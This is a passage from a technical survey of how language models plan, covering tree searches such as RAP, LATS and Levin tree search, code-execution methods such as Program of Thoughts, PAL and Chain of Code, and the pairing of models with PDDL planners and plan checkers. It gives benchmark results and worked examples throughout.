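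In Blocksworld, a state is a list of facts in plain English, for example that the brown block is on the table and the hand is empty. If the action is to pick up the brown block, the model writes that the hand now holds the block and that the block is no longer on the table. The software then removes the facts that are no longer true and adds the new ones. This is the transition function from the definition of a planning problem, except that a language model computes it and may get it wrong.

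In Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues derive the list of legal actions from the domain's rules and the current state instead of having the model generate them. As long as the predicted state is correct, this prevents illegal moves, which were one of the most common mistakes language models made at the time.

The reward for each action has two parts. The first is the log probability that the model assigns to the action, given some solved examples. The second grows with the number of goal conditions that the new state satisfies, and becomes very large when all of them hold.

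RAP explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four operations:

1. Selection: starting from the root, follow promising branches down to a state that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion: add the states that its possible actions lead to, as predicted by the model.
3. Simulation: continue from one of them, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, until the plan reaches the goal or the depth limit.
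4. Back-propagation: use the rewards collected on this path to update the estimated value of every action along it.

The search needs a rule for choosing a branch during selection. If it always took the branch with the best average so far, one lucky early result could keep it from ever trying the others. If it divided its effort evenly, it would waste most of it. RAP uses a standard compromise called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In state s it picks the action a with the largest value of

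Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(c(s, a)) )

Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited state s, and c(s, a) is the state that the action leads to. The square root is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant w sets the weight of that bonus.

Suppose the search has visited a state ten times. It took action A eight times, with an estimated reward of 0.6, and action B twice, with an estimated reward of 0.4. With w = 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and B scores 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the search tries B again. If B's estimate stays at 0.4, then after three more tries of B, B scores 1.12 and A scores 1.17, and the search returns to A. With w = 0.2, the search would have stayed with A from the start.

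Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open-weight model much weaker than GPT-4, on 201 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. The table shows the share of problems solved, grouped by the length of the shortest plan.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
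| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

RAP solved 64% of all the problems with 20 iterations, and GPT-4 solved 48%. With five blocks, at most five actions are possible in any state, so a six-step problem has up to 5⁶ = 15,625 action sequences. Finding a plan in 20 attempts therefore requires good guidance.

With the larger Llama 2 70B, RAP solved 51% of the full set of about 600 problems in ten iterations, while chain of thought solved 5%. RAP still did poorly on longer problems, solving only 9% of those with 12 steps. Its scores rose to 65% overall and 32% at 12 steps when the examples in the prompt had shortest plans of the same length as the test problem's, but choosing such examples requires knowing that length in advance. A year later, o1-preview solved nearly all such problems with no outside search.

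### LATS and Graph of Thoughts

RAP is only as reliable as the model's predictions. In programming or web browsing, a system can often take an action and observe the result instead of predicting it. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a tree search called LATS. LATS uses the same UCT rule, but each state includes the real observations that followed each action.

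The value of a new state s is

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is a score the model gives after reading the observation. SC(s) is higher for actions that the model samples repeatedly from the same state, on the assumption that a frequent suggestion is more likely to be right. After a failed attempt, the model also writes a short account of what went wrong, and the software adds it to later prompts.

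Using GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues solved 44% of Game of 24 problems with LATS, against 40% with RAP and 20% with Tree of Thoughts. LATS had a bigger lead over RAP in programming, where it can run tests on each attempt. It solved 83.8% of the problems in a standard set, against 63.1% for RAP. In a question-answering test, LATS scored 63% and a simple agent scored 32%, but the environment told every method whether its answer was correct, and that feedback would not be available for a real user's question. LATS also has to return to earlier states, so it suits a coding sandbox better than a shop, where the agent may be unable to undo a payment.

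*Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) lets the model merge several thoughts into one, which a tree does not allow. The model can also revise a thought repeatedly. The paper's main example is sorting a list of digits with many duplicates. Models of the time tended to lose or add digits when the list was long, so the model splits the list into short pieces, sorts each piece, and merges the results in stages.

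A few lines of code score each result by counting the neighbouring pairs in the wrong order and any missing or extra digits. If the input is 3, 1, 3, 2 and the output is 1, 2, 3, the order is correct but one 3 is missing, so the error is 1. Besta and colleagues report that sorting quality improved by 62% over Tree of Thoughts while the cost fell by more than 31%. However, a person lays out the sequence of splits and merges beforehand, so the system is closer to a fixed recipe than to a search for a plan. Because code does the scoring, the improvement also doesn't show whether a model can judge its own thoughts.

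### Can a model judge its own states?

For programs, checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In graph colouring, each point of a network must be given a colour so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take exponential time, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections. A language model produces its verdict the same way it produced the solution, rather than by running such a check, and may make the same mistakes.

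Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). They generated 100 small graphs, asked GPT-4 to colour each one, and sent it criticism until it got the colouring right or ran out of attempts. In one version GPT-4 wrote the criticism itself, and in another it came from a short Python loop that checks every connection. GPT-4 did worse with its own criticism than with no criticism, and better with the Python checker's. An earlier study, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), reached the same conclusion on graphs of 10 to 17 points. Self-criticism can lower a score because the model may reject a correct answer and replace it.

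In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Chen and co-authors tested how accurate the judge, which they call a discriminator, has to be. They varied its accuracy artificially by mixing correct verdicts with wrong ones. Tree search worked well with a perfect discriminator, but the discriminator had to be about 90% accurate before tree search clearly beat the much simpler method of generating several complete answers and picking the one it ranked highest. Among the real models they tested as discriminators, GPT-4 was the best on all three datasets, and most open-weight models were mediocre.

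Yao and colleagues anticipated the objection and argued that ratings need only be "approximately helpful for decision making". In a tree search, the ratings guide which states to explore next rather than settle the final answer. If the evaluator overrates a bad state, the search wastes some calls and then explores other states.

Their own experiments give this reply some support. With GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator, the system solved 74% of the Game of 24 problems. It solved 64% when the weaker GPT-3.5 was the evaluator, but only 31% when GPT-3.5 was the generator. In this game, weak suggestions did far more damage than weak ratings. Zhou and colleagues also found that their system's score in the question-answering test fell from 63% to 37% without the model's ratings, so the ratings must have contained useful information.

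If the evaluator rates a dead end as promising, the search loses time, but if it rates the right path as impossible, the search may lose the solution for good. In the crossword experiment, GPT-4 took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling and cut off correct solutions that contained such words. With pruning switched off, the search reached the correct solution to four puzzles, three of which it could not solve with pruning. But when choosing which of the visited grids to submit, it picked the correct one for only one of the four.

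Deeper searches are also more likely to fail. Suppose that at each level the search has a 90% chance of keeping at least one state that leads to a solution. The chance that it still has such a state after the three levels of the Game of 24 is 0.9³, or 73%. After ten levels it is 35%, and after twenty it is 12%. Roughly right judgments from the model can therefore be good enough for the puzzles Yao and colleagues tested but too unreliable for a long plan. Backtracking and wider beams help, but they require more model calls.

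RAP's Blocksworld results can be compared more directly, because Hao and colleagues tested different rewards separately. The first column lists what guided the search.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| The model's answer to whether the step is correct | 14% |
| Number of goal conditions met | 21% |
| Probability of the action | 46% |
| Probability of the action and goal conditions met | 88% |
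| All of these | 91% |

Self-evaluation helped, but it was the weakest of the three guides when used alone, and it added only three points to the other two combined. Most of RAP's success came from combining the model's estimate of which action is usual with a count of satisfied goals.

These experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024. Current models are better at judging partial solutions, but also at solving the problem outright. A model that can reliably tell whether 10, 13 and 13 can make 24 has usually worked through the combinations, so it has already done much of the search itself.

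### Levin tree search: using probabilities instead of ratings

Ratings are expensive as well as unreliable. In the example above, they accounted for 234 of the 245 outputs. Pendurkar and Sharon (2025), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, do without them. Multiplying the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of a thought yields the probability of the whole thought at no extra cost. Their method, Levin tree search, always expands the state with the lowest

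cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

where g(s) is the number of thoughts that lead to the state and π(s) is the product of their probabilities. A state is cheap if it is near the root and the model considers the path to it likely.

Suppose the model gives the left thought a probability of 0.51 and the right thought 0.49. A depth-first search guided by these probabilities goes left and may explore the entire left half of the tree before it tries the right. Levin tree search expands the state with the lowest score first. The two states score 1/0.51 = 1.96 and 1/0.49 = 2.04, so it also starts on the left. But if the next two thoughts on the left have a probability of 0.5 each, their states score 2/0.255 = 7.84, and the search switches to the right.

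This rule comes with a guarantee, which is rare in this field. The search reaches an end state, meaning one where the model has finished its answer, after at most g(s)/π(s) expansions, where s is the end state with the lowest cost. The proof is short:

1. Let c be the cost of that end state. Every state that the search expands before it costs at most c, so its depth is at most c times its probability.
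2. Consider the tips of the part of the tree that the search has expanded. They lie on separate branches, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and their depths therefore add up to at most c.
3. Every expanded state lies on the path to some tip, so the number of expanded states can't be larger than the sum of those depths.

If an answer takes four thoughts and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the bound is 4/0.9⁴, or about six expansions. If each probability is 0.5, the bound is 64. The guarantee applies only to the thoughts that the model happened to sample. It limits the number of expansions needed to reach an end state, but the answer there may still be wrong.

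Pendurkar and Sharon compared the method with guided depth-first search on four small models and limited the number of model queries. In most tests, each thought counted as two queries for depth-first search, which needed a second query to evaluate the thought. The table shows the results for the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a query limit high enough for depth-first search to finish an answer to every problem.

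| Task | Levin tree search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocksworld, 8 steps | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Logical deduction (PrOntoQA) | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Sorting five numbers by swaps | 47.0% | 47.0% |

Levin tree search matched or beat depth-first search in all of these comparisons, and the pattern was the same with the other three models. Depth-first search was slightly ahead at some intermediate budgets because it reaches the end of an answer sooner. Counting an evaluation as a full query may overstate the computation it needs, since a yes or no is shorter than a thought, but the results looked similar when the researchers measured time instead.

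However, a better search could not make up for a weak model. An accuracy of 33% on two-step Blocksworld problems is poor, and the researchers left out the Game of 24 because the smallest model wrote an invalid operation more than 40% of the time. The search will also reach the correct step late if the model gives that step a low probability.

A temperature setting controls how strongly the probabilities guide the search. Pendurkar and Sharon describe three regimes in a shorter conference version from 2026. At a temperature near 0, the search commits early, as depth-first search does. At about 2, it spreads out almost evenly, like breadth-first search, and uses up its budget. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 gave the highest accuracy.

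RAP needs token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), a study of how to make tree search use fewer tokens, ran RAP on Blocksworld with Claude models through an interface that didn't provide them, so it had to use a separate evaluator instead. It covered only ten problems, partly because the calls were expensive.

### Tree of Thoughts as classical search

All these methods reuse algorithms that are decades old. In his 2026 paper, Sharon asks which of their guarantees still hold when a language model supplies the algorithms' components.

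The A* algorithm always expands the state with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h, the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost to the goal. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost, and with an admissible heuristic, the first plan A* returns is guaranteed to be a shortest one. On the 3 by 3 grid, the number of cells between the agent and the door is an admissible heuristic because the agent moves one cell at a time. At the start it gives 2, while the true remaining cost is 7.

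It makes no sense to add Tree of Thoughts ratings to g. A rating such as "sure" or "8 out of 10" expresses how likely a state is to lead to success, so higher is better, while g counts steps and should be low. Sharon notes that taking the negative logarithm of a success probability turns it into a cost, so 0.9 becomes 0.11 and 0.1 becomes 2.3. This fixes the direction but does not make the estimate admissible, because the model can still underestimate the chance of success.

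Sharon surveyed a range of tree searches with language models, including those by Yao, Hao, Zhou and their colleagues, and found none that computes its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. Many use a program to check the finished answer, but all rely on a learned estimate to decide where to search. Even ToolChain* and Q*, which run A*, use learned or model-written guesses for the heuristic, and so lose A*'s guarantee of finding an optimal solution.

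The survey also found that the choice of algorithm tends to vary with the length of the solution. When solutions are short, as in the Game of 24, designers usually keep several candidates at each level and compare them. When solutions are longer, as in the crosswords and in RAP, they usually follow one path to the end before trying another. Sharon describes this as common practice and does not claim that it is the best choice.

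Some standard improvements to search are hard to transfer to states written as text. For example, a list of visited states is useful only if the program can recognise a state it has seen before. Detecting that two different texts describe the same situation is an unsolved problem outside domains with a fixed notation.

Randomness is another problem. Most completeness proofs depend on the successor function returning the same list every time it is given the same state, as a classical one does. A language model may generate different thoughts each time it expands the same state, and there is no guarantee that it will generate them all. A tree search can therefore fail because no plan exists, because the model never generated the right step, or because the evaluator discarded that step.

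## Program of Thoughts: letting an interpreter do the computation

A tree search changes which steps a language model explores, but the model usually still works out the result of each step itself. In November 2022, two research groups introduced Program of Thoughts and Program-Aided Language Models (PAL), methods that have the model write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. An interpreter, the software that executes code, runs the program, and the output is the answer.

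### One problem solved in text and in code

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left?

| Step | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves baked | The bakery baked 200 loaves. | `baked = 200` |
| Loaves sold | It sold 93 + 39 = **132** loaves. | `sold = 93 + 39` |
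| Loaves returned | The store returned 6 loaves. | `returned = 6` |
| Loaves left | 200 − 132 + 6 = **74** | `answer = baked - sold + returned` |

In the text version, the model has to compute the two numbers in bold, and it can get either one wrong. If it writes 122 instead of 132, it will probably answer 84. The program contains neither number, because Python computes both when it runs the code.

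A mistake is unlikely with numbers this small, but the risk grows with larger numbers and longer calculations. Chen and colleagues, who introduced Program of Thoughts, point out that if each addition has a 90% chance of being correct, a chain of 50 additions is correct less than 1% of the time. A program can do the same calculation with a loop of a few lines.

Both groups showed the model the format by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt with instructions but no examples. The model then sometimes wrote its reasoning as comments, which Python ignores, instead of as code. They fixed this by lowering the probability of the "#" symbol, which starts a comment.

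The program still serves as a chain of thought. Python would run the bakery program just as well if its variables were named a, b and c, but such names lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 71.6% to 60.2%. The model scored 45.8% when it had to write the whole calculation as a single equation.

### The results in 2022

Both groups mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Chen and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, five with maths word problems and three with questions about financial reports. With examples in the prompt, Program of Thoughts raised the average score on seven of these datasets from 56.7% to 68.9%. Without examples, it scored 66.1% on the five word-problem sets, against 53.7% for chain of thought, although that baseline came from an earlier study of GPT-3. The paper's "around 12%" gain is in percentage points, and the relative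 gain is more than 20%.

The table shows some of the main comparisons, all with Codex.

| Test | Method | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Program of Thoughts | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| GSM8K | PAL | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | PAL | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Financial reports (FinQA) | Program of Thoughts | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| Counting objects of one kind | PAL | 73.0% | 96.7% |

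For GSM-Hard, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. They compared 25 chains of thought for the new problems with those for the originals. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, so the model had mostly failed at the arithmetic. But PAL's score also fell by 11 points, even though Python did the arithmetic exactly, so the larger numbers must have caused other problems.

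A calculator alone helps less than an interpreter. When Chen and colleagues used one to correct the equations in Codex's chains of thought, the GSM8K score rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%. They explain that the calculator missed many of the equations because its processing was too rigid.

Taking the most common answer from 40 attempts closed most of the gap on GSM8K, where chain of thought reached 78.0% and Program of Thoughts 80.0%. The gap stayed large on FinQA, which often involves numbers in the millions, with chain of thought at 44.4% and Program of Thoughts at 68.1%. Voting can correct occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help when most attempts contain one.

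### Three sources of error

A wrong answer to the bakery problem can come from three kinds of mistake:

- Misreading the problem: the model takes 39 as the number of loaves returned.
- Writing the wrong program: the model subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them.
- Miscomputing: the model adds 93 and 39 and gets 122.

Running the code prevents only calculation errors. In the PAL paper's bakery example, a chain of thought calculates 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the 6 should have been added. A program with the same mistake would also return 62, without an error message.

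Chen and colleagues read 198 answers marked wrong that Program of Thoughts gave to questions about financial tables and text. The program used the wrong values in 47% of them, the wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. The remaining 5% were correct.

Miscomputing can still account for a large share of a model's errors when it works without an interpreter. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, measured this on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, such as sorting, finding shortest paths and dynamic programming. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, solved the problems in three ways:

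| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in text | 17.2% |
| The model writes a program and works through it in text | 17.4% |
| Python runs the same program | 48.8% |

Writing code changed accuracy very little unless Python ran it. When the model worked through the code itself, it got the wrong answer on about two thirds of the problems that Python solved. The model was right and Python wrong in only 1.6% of all cases. Of the failures with Python, 70% were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time.

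The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. All three methods scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, including some standard sorting problems, which may point to a problem with the answer format. Tong and colleagues also report smaller gains for two stronger models on 350 of the problems. GPT-5.4 rose from 42.6% in text to 54.0% with Python, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 52.7% to 77.5%. But Opus got 174 of 330 answers right in text and 107 of only 138 with Python, so its result is weak evidence that the interpreter helped.

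### Chain of Code: imitating the interpreter

Many questions combine steps that are easy to program with steps that are not. Counting sarcastic sentences is easy once they have been identified, but no simple Python function can reliably detect sarcasm. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang et al., 2023) lets the model call such a function without defining it, then has the model predict what the function would return.

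Suppose someone has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and the question is how many fruits they have. The model writes a program that loops over the objects and calls `is_fruit(object)` for each one. The software then goes through the program line by line:

1. It tries to run the line in Python. If this works, it saves the new values of the variables and moves on.
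2. If Python reports an error, it shows the model the question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables.
3. The model writes the values that the variables should have after this line, for example that `object_is_fruit` is true for the orange.
4. Python continues with these values.

The model decides what counts as a fruit, and Python adds up the quantities to get seven.

Li and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that earlier language models had found difficult, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

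| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Python only | 48% |
| Direct answer | 55% |
| The model simulates all the code, tracking the variables | 63% |
| Chain of thought | 72% |
| Chain of Code | 84% |

Python alone did badly because it failed on almost every task that involved judging language. Chain of Code's advantage came from the algorithmic tasks. On tasks mainly about language, it did about as well as chain of thought. Its gain also shrank to six points when the examples in the prompt came from other tasks.

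This design lets the model's mistakes affect the execution again. If the model classifies a pepper as a fruit, Python will add it to the total. RAP has the same weakness when the model predicts a wrong state in Blocksworld.

### From prompts to trained tool use

Researchers soon moved from prompting models to write programs to training them to do so. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, studied which programs make the best training examples. They gave each program a complexity score that combines its structure, such as how deeply its parts are nested, with its logic. One component of the logic score is cyclomatic complexity:

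V = E − N + 2

N is the number of nodes in a diagram of the paths through the program, and E is the number of connections between nodes. With one node per line, the bakery program has four nodes and three connections, so V = 1, which means there is only one path. Each simple "if" or loop adds 1 to V.

Bi and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on equal numbers of simple, medium and complex programs. Training on the medium programs gave the best scores on four sets of word problems, but the difference was minimal in the largest models. The study covers training examples for short maths problems, so it doesn't show how complex a program should be for a planning task.

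According to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026), the next steps were coding agents that repeatedly write, run and correct code, and then reinforcement learning with an interpreter. A model trained this way can run code while reasoning, both to test ideas and to calculate the final answer.

Access to an interpreter does not by itself make a model more accurate. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, access to Python on a set of hard maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 66% to 58%. The model made almost no tool calls, so the changed prompt probably disrupted its usual reasoning. After the researchers trained the model to use Python, it scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

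One example shows how a late tool call can hide a mistake. The untrained model was counting arrangements and got 2,420/32 = 75.625, which is impossible for a count. It then wrote a program based on the same wrong assumptions. The program rounded the result down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer instead of the correct 88.

Training a model to use tools can also make it worse at working without them. When Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model only on examples with tool use, its score without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Even without tools, the model kept writing programs and made up their outputs. Adding text-only examples to the training data raised the score to 49.0%.

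By 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered models with built-in interpreters. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) found that o4-mini ran code in 20 of 30 attempts at a difficult data-structure task on the ChatGPT website, which provides an interpreter automatically. The study's main tests used the API without an interpreter.

### The same models with and without an interpreter

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on 1,000 competition maths problems, chosen so that Python is useful but cannot provide the whole solution. The table shows results for five of the models and the average for all seven.

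| Model | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% | 43.3% |

The average gain was 5.5 points, but results ranged from a gain of 19.3 points for o4-mini to a small loss for GPT-4.1 mini. With the interpreter, the models' mistakes shifted from arithmetic towards logic and unjustified assumptions, as we would expect if execution removes only calculation errors. Some solutions checked many cases with code and presented the result as a proof. This is less of a problem in planning, because a plan that reaches the goal needs no further proof, although a claim that a plan is the shortest, or that no plan exists, still does.

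The interpreter's value also depends on the form of the task. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested o3 on abstract grid puzzles. When the grids were presented as text, additional reasoning helped more than Python did. When they were presented as images, Python helped substantially, probably because the model could use image-processing libraries. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), access to a plain interpreter raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on image tasks from 8.6% to 32.6%.

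Running code can also partly replace long reasoning. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) compared four ordinary models, each able to run code, with versions trained for reasoning. Across eight tasks, the ordinary models generally matched or beat the reasoning models.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, attribute the advantage to the number of tokens each method needs. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but a model checking them in text has to write something for each one. So for any fixed token limit, some problems are too large to solve this way in text but easy to describe in code.

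Lin and Xu also compared a version of Qwen3-8B trained to use Python with a text-only version on 512 hard maths problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the Python version and 1.8% only by the text-only version. The Python version also scored about nine points higher on problems that mainly required abstract insight. It often used code to test conjectures before working out a solution.

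### Why a calculation is not yet a plan

The bakery program works because the model can already identify the calculation that gives the answer. In a planning problem, finding the right sequence of steps is the difficult part.

For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 in the Game of 24, a model could write `print((13 - 9) * (10 - 4))`, and Python would print 24. But the model would have to find this expression before writing the program, so Python would only confirm the result. To find the solution itself, the program would have to try different orders, operations and brackets until a combination gave 24.

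The interpreter also doesn't check a plan unless the program contains the rules. For the grid with the locked door, Python would print "east, east" without an error.

A program doesn't need to search if the model can give it a general rule for solving the problem. In Blocksworld, for example, the program can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This always produces a valid plan if the goal is possible, though often not the shortest one. The Tower of Hanoi also has a short rule, but Sokoban has no known rule that solves every level efficiently, so a program for it normally has to search.

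Tong and colleagues found the largest gain among their main groups of tasks on six NP-hard ones, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. No known algorithm solves such tasks quickly in every case. The models solved 16.8% of these problems when they worked through their programs in text and 69.7% when Python ran the programs. The programs could use PuLP, a library that passes optimisation problems to existing solvers, so the models didn't always have to write the search themselves.

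A breadth-first search takes about the same amount of code for 17 states as for 17 million. Running it still takes time and memory, but the model doesn't have to write out the search in its text. In the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of program from methods in which the model only describes the problem and leaves the search to a ready-made solver.

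## Formal planners and plan checkers behind a language model

A program that searches for a plan needs the rules of the problem and a search algorithm. Classical planners already have good search algorithms and accept any problem written in PDDL, so a language model only has to supply the PDDL. Alternatively, the model can propose a plan itself and have a program check it. Both approaches get a guarantee from the formal software, but that guarantee covers less than it first appears to.

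### One Blocksworld action in PDDL

A planning problem in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file holds what all problems of one kind share, namely the predicates (the kinds of fact that can be true) and the actions. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. In Blocksworld, the domain file defines four actions. This one puts a block on the table:

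```
(:action put-down
  :parameters   (?x - block)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect       (and (not (holding ?x))
                     (clear ?x)
                     (hand-empty)
                     (on-table ?x)))
```

The parameter `?x` stands for any block, so the file needs only one such entry for all the blocks. The precondition allows the action only if the hand is holding that block. The effects make one fact false and three facts true.

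Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, write the transition function as

γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The state s is the set of facts that are true, del(a) contains the facts that action a makes false, and add(a) contains those it makes true. If the hand is holding block b5, putting it down removes "holding b5" from the set and adds the facts that b5 is clear, the hand is empty and b5 is on the table. All other facts stay the same. If the action's definition omitted just the line `(hand-empty)`, the robot could never lift another block after putting one on the table.

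### LLM+P: the model as translator

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, use the language model only at the two ends of the process:

1. The model reads a description of the problem in English and writes the problem file.
2. Fast Downward, a classical planner, combines this with the domain file and searches for a plan.
3. The model translates the plan back into English.

In the paper's example, five blocks stand in one tower, from top to bottom b5, b3, b4, b2, b1. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. When GPT-4 planned this directly, it put b3 on b5 in its second step and then tried to put b2 on b5 in its fourth, although b3 was already there. When it wrote a problem file instead, it invented a predicate called `empty` and left out the fact that b1 is on the table. With one example of a correct translation in the prompt, it wrote a file that Fast Downward could use,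 and the planner returned a valid plan of 12 actions.

LLM+P still needs a person to supply the domain file and one sample description with its problem file. Without the sample, it solved no tasks in any domain. The system also needs to detect when a request is a planning problem, which Liu and colleagues left for future work.

They tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains and gave the planner 200 seconds per task. The table shows how often each method found a valid plan, whether or not it was the shortest. The prompts for both columns included an example.

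| Domain | GPT-4 plans directly | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers and climbing them) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 solved 24 of the 140 tasks directly and 97 with the planner. Requiring a shortest plan lowered LLM+P's score to 20% in Barman and 10% in Tyreworld, because the search ran out of time. Most of the other failures came from GPT-4's translation of the tasks into problem files. In Floortile, for example, the files left the tiles unconnected, so the robots could not move between them and no plan existed.

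### Letting the model draft the rules

Writing a domain file takes expertise that most users don't have. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write one. The model received a description of the domain and then one action at a time, and wrote each action's parameters, preconditions and effects. Whenever it needed a new predicate, it also had to explain it in English, and the software added the predicate to a list for use in later actions. The researchers then repeated the whole process with the full list. This helped because the model might not account for the fact that a cupboard can be closed, for instance, until it has written the action for opening one.

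GPT-4 drafted 41 actions in three domains, and graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in them. The household robot domain, which had 22 actions, accounted for 53 of these errors. Only three were syntax errors, which a validator can detect, and the other 56 were mistakes about the world. In the action for picking up an object, GPT-4 ignored the possibility that something was stacked on top of it. In the action for mashing food in a blender, it wrote that the food was both in the blender and not in it.

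The user doesn't have to read PDDL to correct such mistakes, since the model can translate its draft into English and turn the user's comments into changes. GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than 350 errors in its own drafts, and when the researchers asked it to correct GPT-4's errors, it missed some and sometimes added new ones. With the corrected files, Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all of the Logistics tasks, while GPT-4 alone did so for 15% and 0%. People had to correct each domain only once for all later plans.

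More recent systems try to work without any human help. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an agent that writes, analyses and revises PDDL. In the reported tests, the agent produced executable plans for 89.6% of 106 problems in four unfamiliar domains, compared with 74.5% for the best direct planning method and 45.3% for the best earlier PDDL method. The plans were run in separate simulated environments, so errors in the generated rules could not make a faulty plan appear to work.

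In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had language models write and repair both files. The table shows average scores on four PlanBench domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics with disguised names.

| Model | Plans directly | With generated PDDL and a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

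The planner made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4's direct score is surprisingly low, because the older GPT-5 had solved much larger problems in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Its gain from the planner may therefore partly reflect how the direct test was set up. Neither model gained much from PDDL on travel and scheduling problems from Google's Natural Plan benchmark. These tasks mostly require satisfying constraints, such as finding an hour when everyone is free, rather than planning long sequences of actions.

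### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes, programs check

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes the plan, whereas in LLM+P a classical planner does. Other programs, called critics, then test the plan. A "hard" critic checks correctness, for example by running the plan through VAL, the standard validator for PDDL plans. A "soft" critic, which can itself be a language model, evaluates qualities such as style or fit with the user's preferences.

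Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, implemented the loop as follows:

1. A prompt generator combines the problem with instructions and examples of the required format.
2. The language model writes a candidate plan.
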